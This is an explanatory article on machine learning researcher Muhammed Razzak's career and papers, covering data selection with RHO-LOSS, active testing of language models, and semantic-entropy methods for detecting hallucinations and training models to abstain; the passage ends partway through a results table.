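# Muhammed Razzak and his research on reliable machine learning

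## Who is Muhammed Razzak, and what has he worked on?

Muhammed Razzak is a machine learning researcher from South Africa. He studied engineering at the University of Cape Town and began a doctorate at Oxford in 2020. There he worked on choosing training data for machine learning models and on detecting when a language model is making up an answer. He has since moved to AI for scientific research, first at FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco, and then at Diffractive Labs, a materials company in London. His papers are co-written, typically by five or more authors, and someone else is the first author on most of them.

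### From Cape Town to Oxford

Sources describe Razzak's first degree differently. The *Muhammed Razzak* profile from Rhodes House, the Oxford home of the Rhodes Scholarships, lists a Bachelor of Science in Engineering in mechatronics (a combination of mechanical, electronic and control engineering), with first class honours. On his own undated website, Razzak describes both his BSc and his MSc as electrical engineering and names Fred Nicolls as his supervisor. Both descriptions can be right if the electrical engineering department taught the mechatronics degree, and the *Muhammed Razzak* page from OATML, his research group at Oxford, does place his earlier studies in that department.

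Razzak's first research post was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. According to Rhodes House, he was still studying for his MSc when he worked there on humanitarian AI in the group of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Razzak's own page says he was a research intern and also worked with Kris Sankaran. At some point before Oxford, he was an assistant lecturer in Cape Town's Department of Mechanical Engineering, according to OATML, and he was national chair of the student wing of Engineers without Borders South Africa.

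He went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. The OD Union, his school's alumni association, announced the award in *Diocesan College Rhodes Scholar-Elect (2020) Mr Muhammed Razzak (2014M)*. According to IOL's *9 SA graduates awarded prestigious Rhodes scholarships*, he was then finishing his MSc and planned further study in engineering. He instead joined Hertford College and studied for a DPhil (Oxford's name for a doctorate) in computer science. He also lists a Klaus-Jürgen Bathe scholarship and earlier funding from South Africa's National Research Foundation.

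### The Oxford group

Razzak's doctoral supervisor was Yarin Gal, who leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML) in Oxford's Department of Computer Science. *Yarin Gal*, a speaker biography from the Peruvian university UCSP, credits him with substantial early work in Bayesian deep learning, which aims to measure how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. OATML's *News* page dates his appointment as Director of Research at the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce to September 2023, and the UCSP biography gives him the same title at the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute.

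The group is large and works on many subjects. In the year Razzak arrived, it had 22 papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and at its workshops. Its students led a study in *Science* on which government measures slowed COVID-19, and the group and a Harvard laboratory published a method in *Nature* for predicting which genetic variants cause disease. Much of this work applies methods for handling uncertainty to other researchers' scientific problems, and Razzak's papers do the same.

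During his doctorate, Razzak also held research internships at Microsoft and at the European Space Agency's Frontier Development Lab, a programme that puts machine learning researchers and space scientists on short joint projects. His own page lists both internships but doesn't give dates or describe the work.

In January 2022, while Razzak was at Oxford, OATML listed him as a member of the programme committee, which reviews submissions, for a workshop on machine learning in drug discovery. That September, he, Sören Mindermann and Jan Brauner gave a talk at Meta AI Research on their method for choosing training examples. In November he received an award NeurIPS gave to the top 8% of its reviewers.

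It is less clear whether Razzak has received his doctorate. OATML's page dates his PhD 2020 to 2025 but still describes him as "reading for" the degree. According to FutureHouse's undated profile, he will "hopefully get his PhD from University of Oxford sometime soon". The two accounts would be consistent if 2025 is when he left the group rather than when he received the degree. Neither page gives a thesis title or a graduation date.

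### FutureHouse and Diffractive Labs

FutureHouse builds AI agents for science. In these systems, a language model plans a task, uses tools such as a literature search or a code notebook, and acts on the results. Andrew White, one of its senior researchers, has led projects that include PaperQA, which searches and summarises scientific papers, and ether0, a model trained to reason about chemistry. The profile gives Razzak's title as Member of Technical Staff and describes his work as "advancing AI to automate scientific discovery", but it gives no start date. Razzak is seventh of ten authors on *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, May 2025), a preprint about a system that proposes drug candidates and analyses the laboratory results. This suggests he was connected with FutureHouse by that date.

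FutureHouse has since spun off a company, Edison Scientific, according to NVIDIA's short biography of one of its staff, *Siddharth Narayanan*. Edison Scientific now lists White and Michaela Hinks, another author of Robin, among its leaders.

Razzak appears to have moved to Diffractive Labs. *MADE* (Malik, Doherty and colleagues, January 2026), a paper on testing AI systems that search for new materials, gives his latest affiliation on record as Diffractive Labs alone, without Oxford or FutureHouse. It does not state his job title or when he started. The *Diffractive Labs* entry on Simplify, a jobs site, places the company in London and describes it as pairing machine learning models with laboratory robots, so that predictions and physical experiments inform each other. Diffractive's own site calls the product an "AI Material Scientist". Several others from OATML are also affiliated with the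 company. On the MADE paper, Gal and Shreshth Malik list both Oxford and Diffractive Labs, while Panagiotis Tigas, another of Gal's former students, lists only Diffractive Labs.

### How he describes his interests

Four pages describe what Razzak wants to work on, and they differ enough to suggest a change over time. OATML's page describes him as interested in robust machine learning systems for "heterogenous resource-constrained environments", meaning varied settings where computing power, data or money is short. That fits an engineer who, according to Rhodes House, wanted to solve problems facing communities on the African continent. The page from Oxford's Programme in Comparative Media Law and Policy (PCMLP) has almost the same sentence, but describes the systems as "robust and safe".

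His own website is more technical. It starts with data selection, to save both labels and computation, then covers active learning (letting a model choose which examples people should label), causality and fairness. It also mentions the Microsoft and space agency internships, which the OATML text leaves out, so he probably wrote it later. On FutureHouse's page, the goal has become automated science, and the earlier subjects are listed as his doctoral work: uncertainty in language models, data selection, and the design of experiments.

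The first three descriptions share a theme of scarcity. Methods that need fewer labels or less computing power matter most where both are expensive, although Razzak does not make that connection on any of these pages. The move to automated science keeps part of the theme, because getting a label there means running a very expensive laboratory experiment.

### Work on AI governance

PCMLP lists Razzak as a research assistant to the media scholar Nicole Stremlau, working on the politics and governance of AI and other technologies, with a focus on Africa. The position dates from his doctorate. On his site, he lists it among interests outside his main research and describes it as work on AI governance in Africa at Oxford's Centre for Socio-Legal Studies.

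He has no known publications from that research assistantship. OATML and ML Anthology's *Razzak, Muhammed* page list only technical papers by him, though a research assistant's work often appears in a supervisor's publications without the assistant being named as an author.

His profiles also contain no statement on the risks of advanced AI or on how governments should regulate it. The closest he comes is the word "safe" in his PCMLP biography, but engineers also use that word about things unrelated to AI, such as bridges. Some people close to him have addressed the subject publicly, though their views are not evidence of his. Brauner, his co-author on data selection, wrote an article for *TIME* in August 2023 about extinction risk from AI and its present-day harms, and Gal took his government post a month later.

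### Loss, noise and uncertainty

Razzak's technical papers share a small set of ideas. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training on examples. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat". The model assigns a probability to every possible label, and the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss here is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct label. For the cat photograph, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gave "cat" 90%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. Training computes the average loss over a small batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with the next batch.

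A large model can memorise its training data, so a low loss on that data proves little. To estimate how the model will do on examples it has never seen, researchers measure its average loss on a holdout set, which is data kept out of training.

Razzak's work with Mindermann and Brauner starts from the problem that high loss alone cannot show whether a model has yet to learn an example or should ignore it. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "dog", for instance, a good model will have a high loss on it and can reduce that loss only by learning something false. Large web datasets contain many such errors, along with many near-duplicates.

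A language model uses the same method on text. It predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. The text supplies the labels, and the loss is again −ln p for the word that came next. To answer a question, the model picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. The procedure doesn't check answers against the facts, and a model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one.

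It would help, then, to know when a model is uncertain, which can mean two things. Suppose ten image models, differing only in their random starting points, classify the same photograph. If every model gives "cat" 50% and "dog" 50%, the photograph is probably blurred, and further training is unlikely to help. If five give "cat" 100% and five give "dog" 100%, the average prediction is still 50–50, but the models disagree because their training data did not determine the answer, so training them on a correct label for this photograph would help.

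Entropy can measure the difference. The entropy of a prediction is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible labels. It is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two labels. For both photographs, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69. Subtracting the average entropy of the ten separate predictions gives a score of 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 for the blurred photograph and 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 for the disputed one. Active learning can use this score to decide which examples to send to a human labeller. Bayesian experimental design, one of the doctoral subjects on Razzak's FutureHouse page, extends the idea to choosing the experiment whose result should remove the most uncertainty.

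### Main papers

In machine learning papers, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually led the group, but the order of the other names gives little indication of who did what. Razzak is first author on two of the nine papers below. Gal co-wrote all of them except Robin. Jannik Kossen, another of Gal's doctoral students, co-wrote four, all on language models.

- 2021: Razzak, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Spectral Multi-Image Super-Resolution of Sentinel-2 with Radiometric Consistency Losses*, combined repeated satellite images of a place into one sharper image. Razzak is first author. A journal version followed in January 2023.
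- 2022: *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and not yet Learnt*, with Mindermann, Brauner and eight others, introduced RHO-LOSS, a method for picking training examples.
- 2024: *Semantic Entropy Probes*, with Kossen, Jiatong Han, Lisa Schut, Malik and Gal, looked for signs of a made-up answer inside the language model itself.
- 2024: *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, with Han, Kossen and Gal, continued that work.
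- 2024: *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, with Benedict Aaron Tjandra, Kossen, Kunal Handa and Gal, trained models to decline questions when they are unsure.
- 2024: *Efficient Experimentation for Estimation of Continuous and Discrete Conditional Treatment Effects*, with Tigas, Andrew Jesson, Gal and Uri Shalit, dealt with choosing experiments that show how a treatment's effect varies between people. Razzak is first author.
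- 2025: Robin, with FutureHouse.
- 2025: *Scaling up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, with Gabrielle Berrada, Kossen, Freddie Bickford Smith, Gal and Tom Rainforth, estimated a model's performance from a small number of well-chosen test questions.
- 2026: MADE, with Diffractive Labs.

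## How can a researcher choose the most useful data?

A training run on web-scraped data spends much of its time on examples that the model has already learnt or cannot learn. Razzak has worked on avoiding that waste, and on the related problems of choosing which test questions to label and which experiments to run.

### Why neither hard nor easy examples work

Ordinary training takes small batches of examples in random order. Online batch selection draws a larger batch, scores every example in it, and trains only on those with the highest scores. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) drew ten examples for every one they trained on. This makes sense when there is more data than time to train on it, which is common with data from the web.

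Choosing the examples with the highest loss under the current model, the obvious approach, skips those it has already learnt but keeps selecting mislabelled ones, such as a cat labelled "dog". Their loss tends to stay high as the model improves, because the correctly labelled examples contradict them. Mindermann and colleagues tested this approach on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after randomly switching 10% of the labels. Choosing the highest losses gave a final accuracy of 4%, against 42% with clean labels. With random selection, the switched labels lowered accuracy only from 54% to 50%. Outliers also have high losses, but learning them does little for accuracy because few test examples resemble them.

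Curriculum learning starts with easy examples, which mostly avoids bad labels. But it has no way to skip an example once the model has learnt it. If the model already gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the loss is 0.01, and training on the example barely changes the model but takes as long as training on any other.

### Deriving the RHO-LOSS score

What a researcher wants is the example that would most reduce the loss on a holdout set. Finding it directly would mean training a separate copy of the model on every candidate. Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, H the holdout set, and (x, y) a candidate input and its label. Writing p(H) for the probability of the holdout labels given their inputs,

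ln p(H | D, x, y) = ln p(y | x, D, H) + ln p(H | D) − ln p(y | x, D).

The middle term is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the choice. Since the loss is −ln p, the other two terms are the candidate's loss under a model trained on D, minus its loss under a model trained on both D and H. This difference measures how much the holdout set helps to predict the candidate. It equals how much the candidate helps to predict the holdout set, and is much easier to compute.

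It is still too expensive for a neural network, so Mindermann and colleagues made three approximations:

- Ordinary training replaces exact Bayesian inference.
- The second model trains on the holdout set alone, not on D as well. Its losses then never change, and a single pass before training computes them all.
- The second model is smaller and less accurate than the main one.

The resulting score is the current model's loss on an example minus the small holdout model's loss on it. The second term approximates the loss that would remain however well the model learnt from other data. The difference is the part that training can still remove, hence "reducible holdout loss" and the name RHO-LOSS. Some invented numbers show how it works:

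| Example | Current model's loss | Holdout model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learnt | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mislabelled | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Learnable | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

RHO-LOSS picks the third. Choosing by high loss would pick the second, and choosing by low loss the first.

The approximations change the ranking substantially. On a simple set of handwritten digits, Mindermann and colleagues compared each version with the most faithful one they could feasibly run, an ensemble of five networks retrained after every step. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.76 after the first approximation, 0.63 after the second and 0.51 after the third. The derivation therefore explains why the score is sensible, but the main reason to use it is how well the trained models perform. The small model probably works because a wrong label is hard to predict from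 clean data whatever the model's size.

### Results on seven datasets

The experiments covered five image and two language datasets. For six of them, the paper reports how many passes through the training data each method needed to reach a given accuracy. "Never" means the method did not reach that accuracy during the run.

| Dataset | Target accuracy | Random order | Highest loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
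| Clothing-1M | 69% | 30 | never | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | never | 129 | 65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.5% | 133 | never | 77 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels switched | 47.5% | 116 | never | 65 |
| CINIC-10 | 77.5% | 97 | never | 38 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 90% | 6 | never | 3 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 80% | never | never | 39 |

Clothing-1M is the dataset closest to the intended use. It has over a million web photographs of clothes, many with wrong labels. On average across five network designs, RHO-LOSS matched the best accuracy of random-order training in 18 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was 2 percentage points higher (72% against 70% for one of the designs). A single holdout model, trained on a tenth of the data and only 62% accurate, served all 40 training runs.

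Razzak is one of four equal first authors, with Mindermann, Brauner and Mrinank Sharma. According to the paper's contribution note, Mindermann had the idea for the algorithm, and Razzak implemented the experiments on Clothing-1M, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, among others. So the best-known result comes from an experiment he implemented. He also helped design and analyse the experiments and write the paper, but he is not listed among those who developed the theory.

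### Fewer steps, but not always less computation

A training step has a forward pass, which computes the predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. The forward pass takes about a third of the computation. Scoring needs only forward passes, but on ten times as many examples, so it takes 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, times as much computation as the training step. A full step of RHO-LOSS therefore takes about 4.3 times as much computation as an ordinary step, and the method saves computation only if it cuts the number of steps by more than a factor of 4.3. Several of the speed-ups in the table are smaller than that. On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS needed 2.7 times less computation to match random order, including the computation used to train the holdout model.

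Saving time is easier than saving computation because a laboratory can split the scoring of examples among as many machines as it can spare, whereas adding machines to an ordinary training run brings diminishing returns. Mindermann and colleagues made this argument, but they measured passes through the data rather than hours and did not build the parallel version.

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) retested RHO-LOSS on text. They trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, for fixed periods of 6, 12 and 24 hours, converting all timings to those of one reference graphics card. They counted the time spent scoring data but not the time spent training the holdout model, since many runs can share it. RHO-LOSS did not beat ordinary training on validation loss in any of their comparisons. After 24 hours, its loss on unseen web text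 was 2.16, compared with 2.10 for ordinary training. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, RHO-LOSS scored 75.7 after 6 hours and 77.8 after 24, while ordinary training scored 77.1 and 78.3. The 24-hour gap was within the variation between runs.

They then stopped counting the time spent scoring data and gave both methods the same number of steps in a 12-hour comparison. RHO-LOSS now had a slightly lower validation loss, 2.19 against 2.21, but also a lower GLUE score, 77.2 against 77.8. With scoring time included, the RHO-LOSS run took about 5.3 times as long as ordinary training. Scoring time is therefore only part of the problem, because RHO-LOSS hardly helped even when that time wasn't counted.

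This result is a problem for RHO-LOSS because Mindermann and colleagues had proposed it for web datasets so large that training ends before the model has seen all the data, and Kaddour and colleagues tested it on one. Two differences from Clothing-1M may explain the result. The clothing models saw the same photographs many times, so there were more already-learnt examples to skip. Each photograph also has a single label, which is right or wrong, while a passage of text requires the model to make predictions at many positions, some learnable and some not. Averaging over the passage would blur the distinction between learnable and unlearnable predictions, which the score depends on. Neither paper tests these explanations.

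### Selection for large models since 2025

Later researchers have kept the basic subtraction but changed how they apply it. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) traces several methods back to RHO-LOSS. Two of these, JEST and ACID, choose batches for models that handle more than one kind of data, such as images and text. Another, Rho-1, scores single tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole passages. It leaves the passage intact and ignores the loss on low-scoring tokens.

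In *BLADE* (2026), researchers from JD.com, Oxford and two Chinese universities retested Rho-1 by training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on web pages about mathematics. Training on all the tokens took 315 minutes and gave an average accuracy of 16.7% on nine mathematics tests. Rho-1 kept 60% of the tokens and reached 25.7%, but took 432 minutes. Training on a random 60% of the tokens gave 14.7%. Rho-1 gained very little on a broader mixture of text, averaging 50.6% on eight general tests, against 49.9% for training on all the tokens.

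The large gain in mathematics may come from favouring text that resembles the tests, rather than from skipping noise. In the original RHO-LOSS, the holdout set is a sample of the same kind of data as the training set. Here the second model, usually called the reference model, learnt from collections of mathematics problems, which are much more like the tests than web pages are. The score therefore steers training towards similar text, using extra data that the ordinary run did not have.

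*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) provides better evidence on this point, although it uses a different score. The score estimates how much a training step on each document would lower the loss on a chosen target set. With benchmark questions as the target, the most selective run raised a small model's average accuracy on eight tests from 43.2% to 48.5%, but its loss on general web text got worse. When the target came from the same web pages as the training data, selection did no better than random choice. This suggests that selection for large models mainly helps when the goal is to do well on a particular kind of task, rather than on more of the same data.

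The reference model can also go out of date. In the *BLADE* experiments, the model in training caught up with Rho-1's fixed reference model after about 1,000 steps, and the scores fell towards zero and below, so they no longer separated useful tokens from useless ones. This is a drawback of the second approximation in RHO-LOSS, although Mindermann and colleagues had found no harm from it on their datasets. BLADE restarts the reference model from the current one every 1,000 steps, and reached 29.7% on the mathematics tests in 494 minutes. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) removes the separate model. It estimates the second loss by in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

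Computing time remains the main practical objection. Fan and Jaggi report 28.8 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) for an ordinary training run of their small model. Two earlier selection methods, MATES and OPUS, would need 76.8 and 209 hours for the same amount of text, and both did worse than random choice when given equal computing time. DAiSy takes 33 to 43 hours. It trains a simple linear model to predict each document's usefulness from a precomputed summary of the text, so the language model doesn't have to process rejected documents. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), cutting the training text tenfold cut GPU-hours only 3.9-fold once selection was included.

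### Choosing which test questions to label

Labels can be scarce when a researcher tests a model. Suppose a company has 10,000 unlabelled film reviews and can pay experts to label 100. It could choose the 100 at random and average the model's loss on them. That estimate is right on average, but the estimate from any one sample may be far off.

Active testing, which Kossen, Sebastian Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth proposed in 2021, favours inputs where the model's loss is likely to be high. The loss is unknown without the label, so a second model, the surrogate, supplies its own probabilities for the answer. The score is the cross-entropy between the two models,

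a(x) = −Σ s(y) ln f(y),

where s(y) and f(y) are the probabilities that the surrogate and the tested model give to each label y. If both give "positive" 90%, the score is 0.33. If the surrogate gives it 90% and the tested model 10%, the score is 2.08, and the second review is about six times as likely to go to the experts.

Choosing this way over-represents difficult inputs, so a plain average would make the model look worse than it is. To correct this, each loss gets a weight. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N inputs, the weight is

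v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability of choosing that input at that step. Likely choices count for less and unlikely ones for more, and with random selection every weight is 1. The weighted average is again right on average, but varies less if the surrogate is good.

The original procedure retrained the surrogate as new labels arrived, which is impractical for a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen, Razzak and three others (2025) instead gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and then left it unchanged. They also found that the surrogate could be smaller than the tested model, and that the surrogate's own entropy could replace the cross-entropy. Using the surrogate's entropy means the tested model has to answer only the selected questions rather than the whole pool.

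The main experiments used the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on four tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, classifying that of financial news, detecting hate speech, and judging whether a sentence is subjective. With up to 400 labels, active testing reduced the median error of the estimate by 32% compared with random selection. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for the 70-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, active testing still helped in most cases, but not when the surrogate was too weak for the task.

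Active testing clearly failed in one case, on the film reviews, when the larger model was both the surrogate and the tested model. Berrada and colleagues looked at the 45 reviews with the highest losses and found that 75% had wrong labels. Removing reviews with high losses fixed the problem. The weights probably explain the failure. When both models confidently agree on a review, it has little chance of being selected, so if it is selected and its label is wrong, a very large loss gets a very large weight. The smaller surrogate was less confident and did not fail in this way.

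A company would normally run such a test only once, so it also needs to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time overall and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee, because resampling treats the choices as independent when they are not.

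All these tasks have a short list of possible answers, but people mostly use language models to write free text. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to free-text tasks with a method that needs no training.

### Choosing experiments on people

*Efficient Experimentation for Estimation of Continuous and Discrete Conditional Treatment Effects* (Razzak, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) applies the same thinking to trials. A conditional treatment effect is the difference a treatment makes for people with given characteristics, such as a drug's effect on women over 60. Trials usually assign treatments at random, and may need many participants to estimate effects for such groups. The workshop paper, on which Razzak is first author, covers the case where each person can take part only once.

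The method selects both a person and a treatment, which can also be a quantity such as a dose. It scores each choice by information gain, which is how much the result should reduce the model's uncertainty. The usual measure is the entropy difference from active learning, which is high where models' predictions differ. Suppose ten models all give a patient a 90% chance of recovery with a drug, but without it, five predict certain recovery and five predict none. The score is 0 for giving her the drug and 0.69 for withholding it. She should go into the untreated group, because she can be observed under only one option and giving her the drug would not reduce the uncertainty.

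Trials often enrol people in batches, and the top scorers in a batch may be so alike that one result makes the others redundant. To avoid this, Razzak and colleagues try two methods. Greedy selection builds the batch one choice at a time, while the second method optimises the choices with policy gradients, a reinforcement learning technique.

The work builds on *Causal-BALD* (Jesson, Tigas and colleagues, 2021), which shares four of its five authors. That method uses observational data, where people have already received their treatments, and chooses whose outcomes to measure when each measurement is expensive, as with a tumour biopsy. The method in Razzak's paper also chooses which treatment to give.

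The tests used fully simulated data and two semi-synthetic datasets, one based on a programme for premature babies and the other on cancer genetics. Semi-synthetic data typically combines real people's characteristics with simulated outcomes, because researchers cannot observe what would have happened to a person under the treatment they did not receive. The abstract reports significant improvements over the baseline methods but gives no figures. Simulated outcomes leave out much of what makes a real trial difficult, such as patients who drop out or do not take the drug.

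## Can a language model's internal state show that it is making up an answer?

In three papers from 2024, Razzak and others at OATML used a language model's uncertainty as a warning that it may be hallucinating, which means producing a plausible statement that is false or arbitrary. All three build on semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Lorenz Kuhn, Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023 and published an improved version with Kossen in *Nature* in 2024. Razzak is not an author of either paper.

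### Measuring disagreement in meaning

OATML's blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which accompanied the *Nature* paper, focuses on confabulation, a type of hallucination in which a model makes something up for no particular reason. Confabulated answers tend to change when someone asks again. A model that has learnt the capital of France will answer "Paris" every time, while one that has not might answer "Naples", then "Rome", then "Berlin".

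Counting different wordings would not detect this reliably. Ten answers can all mean Paris and still differ in their wording, and their ordinary entropy would then be ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. Semantic entropy ignores wording, and takes three steps to compute:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement, and an answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.
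3. Take each group's share of the ten answers and compute the entropy of those shares.

The measure is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning. If five answers name Paris, three Lyon and two Marseille, it is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. Razzak's papers use this discrete version of the measure. It can be calculated from the text of the answers alone, so it also works on models whose developers keep the internal calculations private.

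The grouping step can go wrong. "She died in May 1536" entails "She died in 1536", but the reverse is not true, so the two answers fall into different groups. OATML reports a case like this, in which some answers gave a full date and others only the year, which made a consistent model look uncertain. In another case, the second model treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question was which one is inflamed in encephalitis.

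The main drawback is that the method takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, according to OATML. Each question needs 5 to 10 answers, which the second model then has to compare.

### Reading uncertainty from one answer

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to avoid the repeated sampling. As a language model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every layer and word position. In the smallest Llama-2 model, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. If these numbers already reflect how much the model's answers would vary, a simple classifier, called a semantic entropy probe (SEP), should be able to use them to predict the semantic entropy from one answer.

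To build the training data, the researchers had the model answer each question once, always choosing the likeliest next word, and stored a hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers, computed the semantic entropy, and labelled it high or low. The cut-off is the value that leaves the entropies on each side closest to their own average, measured by squared distance. For invented entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.9, it would fall between 0.3 and 1.5. The last step is logistic regression, which fits the formula

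P(high) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each of its numbers, and b is a constant. After training, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer.

The labels come from the model's own samples, so nobody has to supply correct answers. Any set of suitable questions would work. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length answers.

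The researchers took readings at two positions, the end of the answer and the end of the question. The latter reading comes before the model starts answering, so a system could use it to decline a question or pass it to a person without generating anything. Both readings require access to hidden states, so outsiders cannot use SEPs on a model they can reach only through a company's website or programming interface.

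### What the probes detected

Kossen and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Mini and two sizes of Llama-2, all now old models. They took questions from four standard datasets, TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and the biomedical BioASQ. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

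Probes distinguished high semantic entropy from low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of short answers, and slightly lower before the answer began. Some of the highest scores are less impressive than they look, because a probe can score well on BioASQ by recognising the type of question. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings and so tend to have low entropy.

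Another experiment tested whether the probes were tracking the model's uncertainty or some unrelated pattern. Each TriviaQA question comes with a passage that makes the answer easy to find, but the other experiments left these passages out. Adding them raised the accuracy of the smaller Llama-2 from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, from a concentration around 0.9, although the probe had been trained without the passages. This is good evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty, but it might react to any added text, and a test with irrelevant passages would have helped to check this. The paper also reports 64.8% accuracy for the same model on TriviaQA in its other short-answer experiments, and does not explain why accuracy without the passages was only 26% here.

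High entropy is a useful warning only if it predicts wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues compared SEPs with accuracy probes, which are the same kind of classifier but trained on whether each answer was correct. When the test and training questions came from the same set, the two performed similarly. Depending on the model, the average difference ranged from 2.0 AUROC points (hundredths) in favour of accuracy probes to 2.8 in favour of SEPs. On question sets not seen in training, SEPs did better for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Methods that sample ten extra answers, including semantic entropy itself, did better than both kinds of probe.

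The advantage on unfamiliar questions matters because a deployed system rarely gets the same mix of questions as its training data. Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the advantage. The spread of a model's answers is a property of the model, so it may be easier to find in the hidden states than correctness, which depends on outside facts. An accuracy probe may also learn which topics in the training set the model is bad at, or other shortcuts that don't carry over to other questions.

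Kossen, Han and Razzak are equal first authors. According to the paper's contribution note, Kossen conceived the project and wrote the paper, while Han wrote the code and ran all the experiments. Razzak, Kossen, Lisa Schut and Shreshth Malik first explored and refined the idea at a hackathon, where they got positive preliminary results. Razzak and Kossen then mentored Han throughout the project. Schut also advised on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and Malik made the original plots. The workshop version, by Han, Kossen and colleagues (2024), lists Han first.

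### Neurons that affect uncertainty

A probe can find information that the model never uses in a hidden state. To show that part of a model affects its uncertainty, researchers have to change that part and see whether the answers change. Han, Kossen and colleagues did this later in 2024 in *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, with Razzak as third author.

An SEP gives a weight to every number in the hidden state, and each number is the output of one "neuron". To narrow down the neurons, Han and colleagues first trained probes with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty of λΣ|w| to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty drives most weights to exactly zero and leaves those that help prediction most. The abstract describes the remaining set of neurons as "very small", without giving a count, and reports that it predicted semantic entropy as well as the full set did.

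Changing these neurons changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers, which is stronger evidence than a correlation and suggests a way to control uncertainty directly. Such control would not necessarily make a model more accurate, since lowering the entropy could make it repeat one wrong answer.

### Training a model to decline

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024), Benedict Aaron Tjandra, Razzak, Kossen and colleagues used the measure to change what a model does when it is uncertain. The three are equal first authors. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,000 training questions from each of the same four question sets.

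For each question, they had the model generate one standard answer with very little randomness and ten more varied answers, and they computed semantic entropy from those ten. If the entropy was above a threshold, they trained the model to respond "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, they trained it to give its standard answer. They tried nine thresholds between 0.25 and 2.25 and kept the one that worked best on separate validation questions.

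Accuracy on the questions that a model chooses to answer is a poor measure of success, because a model could do well by answering only a handful. Tjandra and colleagues therefore introduced the accuracy-engagement distance. If a model gets C of D questions right and I wrong, and declines the rest, its distance from a perfect model is

AED = √[(I² + (D − C)²) / 2D²].

A lower AED is better. A model that answers every question and gets 70% right has an AED of 0.30. One that declines every question has an AED of 0.71, and one that gets every question wrong has an AED of 1.

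The researchers compared their method with two versions of an earlier one. R-Tuning trains a model to decline the questions it got wrong, so the method requires knowing the correct answers. R-Tuning-U uses ordinary entropy, which treats every new wording as a different answer. In the table, "familiar" means the test questions came from the same set as the training questions.

| Test | Original model | Semantic entropy | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U |
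|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence answers, familiar | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.399 | 0.521 |
| Sentence answers, unfamiliar | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.438 | 0.541 |
| Short answers, familiar | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.469 | 0.438 |
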